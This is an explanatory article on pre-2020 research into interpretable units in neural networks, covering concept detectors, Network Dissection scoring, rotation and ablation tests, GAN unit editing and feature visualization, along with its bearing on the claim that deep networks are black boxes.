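# Interpretable Units Found in Vision and Language Networks Before 2020

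## The claim that deep networks are black boxes, and what would count against it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules it follows by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right. The finished network comes with no explanation of what its parts do, so engineers, journalists and many researchers came to call deep networks (those with many layers) black boxes. Between about 2012 and 2020, other researchers looked inside trained networks and found parts whose meaning a person can state, such as a unit in an image network that responds to lamps, or a single number in a text network that separates favourable reviews from hostile ones. Whether such findings refute the black-box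 view depends on what people mean by "black box" and how much a finding must show to count against it.

### Units, weights and directions

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that just replaces negative values with zero. A unit with inputs x₁ … xₙ and weights w₁ … wₙ computes

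a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is a constant and f is the fixed function. The result, a, is the unit's activation; Hinton (1989) used the terms "state" and "activity level" for the same thing. Once training ends the weights stay put, while activations change with every input.

Units are arranged in layers. The bottom layer receives raw data such as pixels, each layer passes its activations to the next, and the top layer gives the answer. During training, a program repeatedly compares that answer with the known correct one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers do not decide what each unit will respond to. The image classifier AlexNet has more than 60 million weights, as Aaron Bornstein noted in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016).

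A direction is a weighted sum of unit activations, v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ, treated as one quantity. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. With only two units, a layer's state is a point on a graph whose axes are the units, and a direction is any line through the origin. One unit tracks a concept that lies along its axis, but when a concept lies at a slant, both units look like mixtures even though the slanted direction represents only that concept.

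A network's accuracy cannot show whether its individual units are interpretable. Let f(x) stand for all the activations in a layer and g for everything the network does afterwards, so that the output is g(f(x)). If we rotate the activations with a matrix Q and have the next step undo the rotation, the output is g(QᵀQf(x)), which still equals g(f(x)), but each unit is now a mixture of the old ones. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied a random rotation to an upper layer of AlexNet and found that the number of distinct visual concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Earlier work had reported no difference between single units and random combinations of them, but in this layer, at least, training had tended to align concepts with single units.

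### Image, recurrent and transformer networks

Most image networks of the period were convolutional. A unit in such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, producing a map of where its pattern occurs. The whole map, also called a channel, counts as one unit. Lower layers tend to respond to colours and textures, while upper layers more often respond to objects and their parts.

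Recurrent networks read text one character or word at a time. Their memory is a list of numbers, called cells, that they carry from each step to the next. A cell can hold its value over many steps, so it can in principle record that a quotation has opened and not yet closed.

Transformers, the family behind today's large language models, process many positions in a passage at once. Their attention layers move information between positions, and their multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers then work on each position separately. When researchers argue about neurons in language models, they mean the hidden neurons of the MLP layers. Each of these neurons adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running total that the network keeps at each position (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The neuron is therefore a unit that can be studied through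 what activates it, and its contribution to the total lies along a fixed direction.

### The black-box view in four premises

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a network to steer a Humvee when the vehicle swerved at a bridge. Davide Castelvecchi retold the episode in 2016, in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*. Pomerleau found the fault only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. It had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road, and the look of the bridge threw it off. Castelvecchi's explanation of why the search had been so hard, and of what followed from that, contains nearly the whole black-box view. It comes apart into four premises:

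1. Diffuseness: a network's knowledge lies across all its weights, so no part has a job of its own.
2. Illegibility: inspecting the parts therefore tells a person nothing.
3. Outside explanation: any explanation must come from outside the network, or else a transparent model must replace it.
4. Kind and size: all this holds for deep networks as a kind, and gets worse as they grow.

The theory behind diffuseness is older than deep learning. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted a local scheme, with one unit for each thing, with a distributed scheme, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Storing a new item in a distributed scheme slightly changes many weights, so the item has no single location. One benefit is generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it automatically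 raises its estimate that gorillas do too, because the two patterns overlap and share weights. But the same chapter let each active unit stand for a "microfeature" of the item, and confined distributed patterns to specialised modules. The popular version of the premise therefore goes further than Hinton and colleagues did, since they denied that a memory is stored in one place but not that individual units have functions.

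Knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable, so the claim that networks are illegible needs a separate argument. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that those neurons mostly stand for concepts related to the fact. The usual argument for illegibility was the sheer quantity of numbers in a network. In 2017 Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node, and that such a trace would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". He is surely right about the trace, but that does not settle whether a shorter description could be true. Programmers understand word processors, even though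 a log of every instruction a word processor executes would also be unreadable.

A hospital case shows why people looked for explanations outside the network itself. Nautilus recounts how a team in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could go home. The neural networks were the most accurate. A rule-based model, whose rules doctors could read, recommended sending home patients with asthma, for whom pneumonia is especially dangerous. The hospital had always put them in intensive care, where they did well, so the records made asthma look protective. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but they had no readable rule that would reveal it. One response is to keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for its output without examining its inner parts. For instance, a researcher might feed it a picture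 of a cat piece by piece to see which pieces produce the label. The other response is to use a readable model instead, such as the rule-based systems that Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, builds for medical diagnosis and prison sentencing.

The last premise extends a complaint about particular networks to a whole class. At a conference in 2016 David Gunning, who ran the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed a chart that placed deep learning as a whole at the accurate and least understandable end of the range. The prediction about size had reached headlines by 2023, when The Conversation published *AI will soon become impossible for humans to comprehend*. Whether larger networks are harder to understand depends partly on the measure. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many MLP neurons a language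 model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number to examine rose about twentyfold.

All four premises blur the difference between "nobody has read it yet" and "it cannot be read". Bornstein's Nautilus article reports in its text that nobody quite knows how modern networks work, and in its subheading that some people insist interpretation is impossible. The milder statement describes the state of research on a given date. In 2016 it was a fair description of nearly all of any large network, and it is a good reason for caution in a hospital, but it is not a reason to stop looking inside. Illegibility and the demand for outside explanation both require the stronger statement. That statement is about the networks themselves,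 so experiments can contradict it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the neurons of a language model could have failed to be interpretable: single neurons might rarely have played an identifiable role, each might have reacted strongly to a range of inputs that no short description covers, or the descriptions might have been too vague to predict when a neuron fires.

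### Four grades of evidence

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Few of the early findings came close to this, but they did supply four grades of evidence, each meeting a stricter standard than the one before.

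The lowest grade of evidence is a match between a unit's activity and a concept that people have a name for. Bau and colleagues measured this in images by how far the regions where a unit is most active overlap with regions that people had labelled "lamp", "wheel" and so on. A unit counts as a concept detector if its overlap with some concept passes a set threshold. But matches are easy to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish.) A match therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network, or with random directions, before it counts for much.

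The next level of evidence comes from intervention, where a researcher changes the unit and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as it should if the proposed meaning is right. The most common form is ablation, which is switching the unit off or fixing its value.

An invented example shows that these two grades can differ widely. Suppose a network sorts street photographs into wet days and dry days, and 950 of the 1,000 photographs that most activate one of its upper units contain an umbrella. If the network relies on umbrellas to identify wet days, switching this unit off should make it classify fewer photographs as wet. Now suppose the network's score for "wet" is 2.0 times the activation of a different unit, which responds to shiny road surfaces, plus 0.01 times the activation of the umbrella unit. For a photograph of a rainy street where the road unit's activation is 5 and the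 umbrella unit's is 8, the score is 10.08. Switching the umbrella unit off lowers the score to 10.00, and the network still classifies the photograph as wet. The label "umbrella" correctly describes when the unit is active but explains almost nothing about how the network distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

Interventions can also mislead. Switching a unit off may have no effect because the network doesn't use it, or because another unit with the same function takes over. Ruling out the second possibility requires testing groups of units. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) notes that a network of realistic size has too many combinations to test them all, so researchers approximate. Successful interventions are also hard to interpret. Even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one part, researchers can sometimes alter its knowledge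 of that concept by changing another part, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). A successful intervention therefore shows that a unit makes a difference, but not whether other parts do too.

Evidence of mechanism ranks above evidence from intervention. It uses the weights to explain how a unit works, including which earlier units drive it and how it affects later ones. In the umbrella example, a researcher could have predicted the result of the ablation from the weights 2.0 and 0.01 without running it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses the weights of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a single sample text to identify hundreds of neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding text, including some that were not active on the sample. Evidence of this grade is still scarce. Goodfire,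 an interpretability company, has said that the field has found plenty of structure in what networks represent but little about how their weights compute with it.

Coverage is the share of a network's units, or of its behaviour, that an interpretation accounts for. A few clearly interpretable units prove little about the rest, especially if someone went looking for them, and Sajjad and colleagues note that researchers who inspect units by eye have to work from a shortlist. Estimates of coverage also depend heavily on the denominator. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one language model (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. In the same month *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gave the view of Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research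 Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both estimates could be roughly right, because researchers can know the main job of most units and still understand very little about how the network uses them together.

The early findings bear on different premises of the black-box claim. Image units that match named objects count against the premises that concepts are spread across many units and that people cannot read what a network has learned, though at first the evidence was only a match. Pictures synthesised to excite a unit bear on the same two premises and do not depend on which photographs a researcher collected. Circuits, which are groups of units together with the weights between them, also challenge the idea that explanation has to come from outside the network, because they offer a mechanism. Recurrent cells and the review-sorting unit,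 which were found in text models, test whether the black-box claim holds for deep networks in general, and some of that work includes interventions. Word embeddings, which give each word a list of coordinates, support the first premise but count against the second, since a direction across many coordinates can be meaningful. The same is true of superposition, the later hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Small networks cannot test the claim that size makes things worse, and for large language models the answer depends mainly on how much of the network can be explained.

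## Concept detectors: image units that match a named object, part or texture

Image networks are a natural place to look for interpretable units because a person can look at the images that activate a unit and see what they have in common. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct the frames, without labels. They then tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which were faces. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from other images. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, and the best unit on a similar test with cats reached 74.8%.

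Those figures are less impressive than they sound. Most of the test images contain no face, so a detector that always answered "no face" would score 64.8%. Choosing the best of many units, at the best of 20 thresholds, also raises the score. This selection alone added only a point or two, since the best unit in the same network before training scored 67.0% on faces and 66.0% on cats. When Le and colleagues removed the training frames in which a standard program found a face, and trained again, the best face unit fell to 72.5%. The original unit had therefore learned something about faces from seeing them, although it still misclassified nearly one image in five.

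Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, then questioned whether single units were special. Earlier researchers had picked one unit and collected the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the unit with a random direction, meaning a randomly weighted sum of the layer's activations, and collected the images that made this sum largest. In both a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, the images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as the images for a unit did. One random direction in the digit network picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

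If a label on a unit were no more informative than a label on an arbitrary mixture of units, that would strongly support the premise that knowledge is diffuse. But Szegedy and colleagues' evidence for this was rows of pictures judged by eye, without a score. They also pointed out that inspecting the top-activating images does not explain how a network behaves on other inputs.

In 2015 Bolei Zhou and others at MIT reported units that detect objects in networks that had learned only to classify scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes how they showed three people the image patches that most activated each unit and had them write a short phrase for it. One unit responded to table lamps. Such units make sense in a scene network, because objects are good clues to where a picture was taken. But people cannot inspect every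 unit of a large network this way. The phrases also did not resolve Szegedy and colleagues' objection, since the same people might well have found phrases for random directions too.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) matches units to concepts by calculation instead of human judgment. It treats each unit's activations as an outline of one concept in every image and scores how accurate that outline is.

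The researchers first merged several collections of labelled photographs into one, called Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"). It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours, textures and materials to parts, objects and whole scenes. Most labels mark which pixels show the concept. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

They then ran every Broden image through the network and recorded each unit's activation map, which shows how strongly the unit responds at each position. For each unit k, they found the threshold Tₖ that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions across all images, and ignored activations below it.

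An activation map is much coarser than a photograph. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network deeper than AlexNet, turns a picture 224 pixels wide into a grid 14 cells wide. The method therefore stretches the map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between cells, and marks every pixel where the stretched map reaches Tₖ. Let Mₖ(x) be the marked region of image x and L꜀(x) the region that people labelled with concept c. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

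IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|.

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over all images that have labels of the same category as c. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A unit counts as a concept detector if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04, and it takes the label of its highest-scoring concept. To rate a whole layer, the researchers count its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts with at least one unit, so ten dog units count once.

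A cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 4,000 pixels, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, and the score is 400/4,600, or 0.087. This is more than twice the cut-off, so the unit qualifies as a lamp detector, although 60% of the pixels it fires on are outside lamps and it misses 90% of the lamp area. With the same areas, 193 shared pixels would have been enough to qualify.

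The match is still far better than chance. If those 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the total, there are 200,000 pixels, and lamps cover 2% of them. A unit that fired on 1,000 pixels at random would hit about 20 lamp pixels, whereas this one hit 400. A unit that fires on only 1,000 pixels can score at most 0.25, because it can cover no more than a quarter of the lamp pixels.

A real unit with almost the same score as this invented one was quite a good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a variant of the method to a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 in its last convolutional layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. The researchers then used only that unit's peak activation to tell airliners and warplanes from other objects in a separate collection of photographs that the network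 had not trained on. This was correct 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. IoU heavily penalizes imprecise outlines, so a unit with a low score can still be good at detecting whether an object is present.

The label also depends on the activation threshold. When Zhou and colleagues included weaker activations, more units counted as detectors of colours and textures. Two units whose strongest responses picked out paintings and horses both became detectors of brown. The label "horse detector" therefore describes the unit's strongest responses, while its weaker responses are much less specific.

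### Human ratings and the rotation test

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues paid online raters to look at 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit in a scene-classifying AlexNet and decide whether a given phrase described most of them. The raters first judged the phrases that people had written for the 2015 study, and a unit counted as interpretable if they accepted its phrase. For the interpretable units only, raters then judged the automatic label, and a second group judged the human phrase again.

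| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase accepted again | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The second column counts the units that people could describe. Network Dissection could describe fewer of them, about 138 in the fifth layer (71% of 194, or 54% of the whole layer) and about 21 of the 96 units in the first. What the units respond to also changes with depth. By Zhou and colleagues' count, 36 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer responded to colours, while 114 of the 194 in the fifth responded to objects.

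These ratings rest on the top few images, as did the evidence of Szegedy and colleagues, so they cannot show that units are better than random directions. The rotation test by Bau and colleagues can show this, because it distinguishes between two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a trained layer are interpretable, and units are interpretable only because they are directions like any other. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual, and training lines them up with the units. Under the first hypothesis, randomly rotating the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer should leave about as many concepts with a matching unit. Instead, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger rotations reduced it more.

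Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of concept detectors fell in both. To test whether a network could learn from the rotated features without anything to undo the rotation, they retrained the upper layers from scratch. The network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated features and 51.9% with the originals.

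The test refutes the claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions, at least for these layers and this measure of meaning. But it compares units only with random directions, so a well-chosen combination of units might still match "lamp" better than any single unit does. The concepts that no longer match single units after the rotation also remain in the layer, represented by combinations of units.

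A comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that random directions looked so meaningful in 2013 because a few extreme examples can make a direction look purer than it is. They compared the best single unit for each of several concepts with the best mixed unit after rotation. For "head", the mixed unit's top images looked perfectly consistent, but its score over the whole dataset was lower than the single unit's.

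How well units align with concepts also depends on how the network is trained. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged (50.5% against 50.0%) but substantially reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network's axes rotate more freely. Networks trained without human labels, to solve jigsaws made from photographs or predict the order of video frames, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

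ResNet, the deepest of the four architectures in the original comparison, had the most unique detectors, and AlexNet had the fewest. This is weak evidence against the premise that larger networks are less readable. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks, and when they divided by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. Widening AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

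### Missing labels and shared concepts

A method that works from a list of labels can find only what is on the list. Zhou and colleagues note, for example, that Broden has no label for "the corner of a room", and that a unit responding only to the legs of wooden stools would score badly on "chair". These gaps make the method undercount interpretable units, so they do not weaken the finding that such units exist.

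Wrong labels are a more serious problem. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, people wrote "windows" and Network Dissection chose "chequered". Both labels fit the images that activate the unit most strongly, but only "chequered" implies that it should respond to a chessboard. Raters rejected 29% of the automatic labels even in the layer where the method did best, so a single label is better treated as a hypothesis about a unit than as a finding.

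Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, questioned the search for one unit per concept. A layer has a few hundred units, but a network that interprets everyday scenes probably needs many more concepts, so at least some concepts must be combinations of units. To find these combinations, they trained a set of weights for each Broden concept. In their outlining task, they added up the weights of the units above their thresholds at each pixel and used the sum to predict whether the pixel shows the concept. Using a single unit is equivalent to choosing one possible set of weights, so single units and combinations can be compared directly.

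In AlexNet's fifth layer, combinations of units matched or beat the best single unit at outlining the concept for 75.7% of concepts, and at detecting whether it was present for 88.1%. Outlining worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Units also responded to several concepts. For example, one responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Scores summed over the whole dataset hide misses in individual pictures. In many pictures of dogs and trains, the best single unit for the concept missed it completely, often because the unit never reached its threshold.

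Combinations do better partly because they have many more numbers to adjust. More surprisingly, single units did better for about a quarter of the concepts in the outlining task. Fong and Vedaldi traced those cases to concepts with few training examples and to very small objects. The weights within combinations were also very uneven. For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, the units that did well on their own tended to receive larger weights.

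Net2Vec supports the premise that concepts are spread across units, but only mildly. An object draws on roughly 16 of 256 units, and the weights show which ones, so the finding doesn't support the claim that the representation is illegible. The lists of weights were also meaningful in themselves, since the list for "dog" was closest to those for "cat" and "horse".

### Whether selective units matter

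A unit can match a concept perfectly well without the network making much use of it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to find out whether the most specialised units are also the most important. They gave every unit a class selectivity index,

s = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average on all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything has s = 0, and one that responds to a single class has s = 1. The researchers then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did.

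Morcos and colleagues found that removing units with a higher selectivity, s, did not generally do more damage. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a large ImageNet classifier, selective units were also no more important than others. Networks forced to memorise randomly shuffled labels depended more heavily on single units than networks that had learned real patterns. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even be harmful.

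Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but measured accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of place, they switched off one unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the fifth layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

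The two sets of results are compatible, because large losses in a few classes barely change an average over hundreds. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. With ten classes, the same loss would lower it by 2.3 points, so this explanation fits the ImageNet result better than the results on digits and CIFAR-10.

Picking out the worst-hit class can also mislead, since the largest of 365 changes will look big partly by luck. To address this, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, and found that this did less damage to particular classes. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, based on the unit's match with each Broden concept. For units in networks it had not trained on, the classifier named the right class 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. What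 a unit responds to therefore helps predict what the network loses without it, which is much stronger evidence than a match alone.

The 2020 study of VGG-16 extended this to groups of units. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, and Bau and colleagues ranked them by how much each one's removal hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four turned out to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on separate ones:

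| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

As with ski resorts, removing the 20 most important units for a class sharply reduced accuracy on that class, to an average of 53.0% across all 365 classes, which is close to guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points. This network therefore relies on a small part of the layer for any one decision, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no part has its own function. However, the researchers chose these units by their importance, not their labels, so the experiment does not show that every one of them has a clear meaning.

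In the same paper, Bau and colleagues used the labels to explain a kind of mistake that Szegedy and colleagues had discovered in 2013, in which changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. When Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so that VGG-16 classified it as a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active. Units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the picture contained none of those things. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units whose activity changed most were the ones most important to the true class and the false one.

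The dispute also depends on what "selective" means. The index that Morcos and colleagues used measures selectivity for the classes a network has to name, such as "ski resort", whereas Network Dissection tests for concepts such as snow, which many classes share. Suppose a network has ten classes, five of which are things with legs. A perfect leg detector that was equally active on those five and silent on the rest would score only 0.38 on the class selectivity index. Bau and colleagues found that the units that mattered to many classes had the clearest concepts, while those that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues had warned that they had not measured selectivity for features and that their result might not apply to it.

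Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, later argued that switching off a unit in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. Instead of ablating units, they added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded class selectivity. A ResNet18 (an 18-layer network) trained to be less selective gained over 2 points of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of about 2 points. Raising selectivity above its usual level lowered accuracy in every network.

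Leavitt and Morcos tested whether their penalty had only moved class selectivity from single units into mixtures of units, as a rotation does, and found that it had reduced selectivity there too. Networks trained to avoid class selectivity can therefore classify images well with very little of it in their units. Ordinary training does produce selective units, however, and the ablations show that the resulting networks depend on them for particular classes. Selectivity may matter most early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning in the first passes through the training data.

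### Editing pictures by switching units on and off

Removing a unit from an image-generating network has an effect that can be seen in the picture, rather than measured as a change in a percentage, as in a classifier. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. They used the same overlap score to find units that match objects, but compared the activations with objects that a separate program had outlined in the generated image. One unit in a generator of dining-room images matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and it did so for tables of different colours and materials, seen from different viewpoints.

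Because the unit is active before the picture exists, it cannot be detecting a table. It might help to produce one, or merely be active whenever other units do. To separate these possibilities, the researchers forced a set of units U to zero, which gives an image x_a, and then to a high fixed value, which gives an image x_i. They defined the average causal effect of the set on an object class c as

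δ = E[s꜀(x_i)] − E[s꜀(x_a)],

where s꜀ marks the pixels that show c and E is the average over many images and positions. If the units cause trees, trees should appear in x_i and vanish from x_a. Objects usually depended on several units together, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all. The researchers therefore gave every unit a dial between 0 and 1, let an optimisation program turn the dials to make δ as large as possible, and included a penalty that kept the set small.

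Bau and colleagues later found that, in a generator of church pictures, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 images and left the buildings unchanged. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the generator filled in the wall and windows behind it. In *GAN Dissection*, the team also put their knowledge of the network's units to practical use, improving the pictures by switching off units they had identified as responsible for visible flaws.

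The units controlled the objects only partly, and switching off the 20 units left nearly half of the tree area in place. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows but only shrank the tables and chairs. One likely reason is that several units can represent the same object. The dining-room generator had 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables in a single layer of 512. Windows also often appeared in kitchen pictures even when the unit that best matched them was inactive.

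Bau and colleagues took the 20 units in an image generator that best matched doors and forced them on at chosen locations. Doing this on a church wall produced a door in a size and style that suited the building, but doing it in the sky or on a tree had almost no effect. The label "door" is accurate for these units, but it does not explain why their effect depends on location. That depends on how later layers combine the door units with everything around them.

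## Preferred images: pictures synthesised to excite a unit

Feature visualization needs neither the labelled concepts of Network Dissection nor a collection of photographs to search. A program synthesises an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, and a person looks at this "preferred image" to judge what the unit detects. In symbols, the program looks for

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)],

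where x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For a whole channel, a(x) is the average activation over all positions.

### How a program makes the image

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay the same. Feature visualization keeps the weights and adjusts the image. The program starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which shows how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes every pixel a little in the helpful direction,

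xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇[a(xₜ) − λR(xₜ)],

where η is the step size, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps per image. Pixels can change by tiny amounts and words cannot, so synthesising text that excites a language model's neurons takes other techniques.

Without a penalty or some other constraint, the program produces a noisy image that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing in particular. This can happen because small changes to many colour values add up. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a unit's activation is a weighted sum of them, with weights that average 0.01 in size. If the program moves every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction its weight favours, the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, though a person would hardly notice the change.

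The noise is also very fine-grained. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they suspect the cause is layers that skip positions as they move across the image. Suppose a unit subtracts the right-hand pixel from the left-hand one in a pair, then skips to the next pair. On a row of alternating white and black pixels, 1 0 1 0 1 0, every pair gives 1. If the row shifts by one pixel, every pair gives −1. If a program shifts the image randomly before each step, the pattern therefore adds nothing to the unit's response on average. A dog's face 100 pixels wide still excites the same channel after the shift, at a neighbouring position. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels at every step, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

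One common choice for R(x) penalises fine patterns directly by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 1 0 1 0 1 0 has a penalty of 5, while 1 1 1 0 0 0 has a penalty of only 1. But the penalty also discourages real edges, which many units detect.

### How the pictures became recognisable

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They rescaled the image after every step to keep the sum of its squared pixel values constant, instead of adding a penalty. Under this constraint, the best image for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of the unit's weights. Deeper units could have many different best images, so they repeated the search from nine random starting points. To their surprise, most starts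 led to roughly the same pattern, and the pattern found for one unit mostly did not excite the others as strongly.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, penalising the sum of squared pixel values. They maximised a class's score rather than its probability, because a program can raise the probability of "dog" just by making every other class less likely. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski and colleagues combined several new penalties and got clearer images. In 2016 Anh Nguyen and others searched only among the outputs of an image generator, so every candidate already looked realistic.

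Olah and colleagues order these methods by how strongly they constrain the picture. An unconstrained method produces noise, while the most constrained one just searches a collection of photographs. Generators give the most realistic pictures, but they make it unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. Olah and colleagues chose a middle course, without a generator, and published pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. Most later tests used their method. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may bias the picture, and describes newer methods that search for a text prompt to give an image generator.

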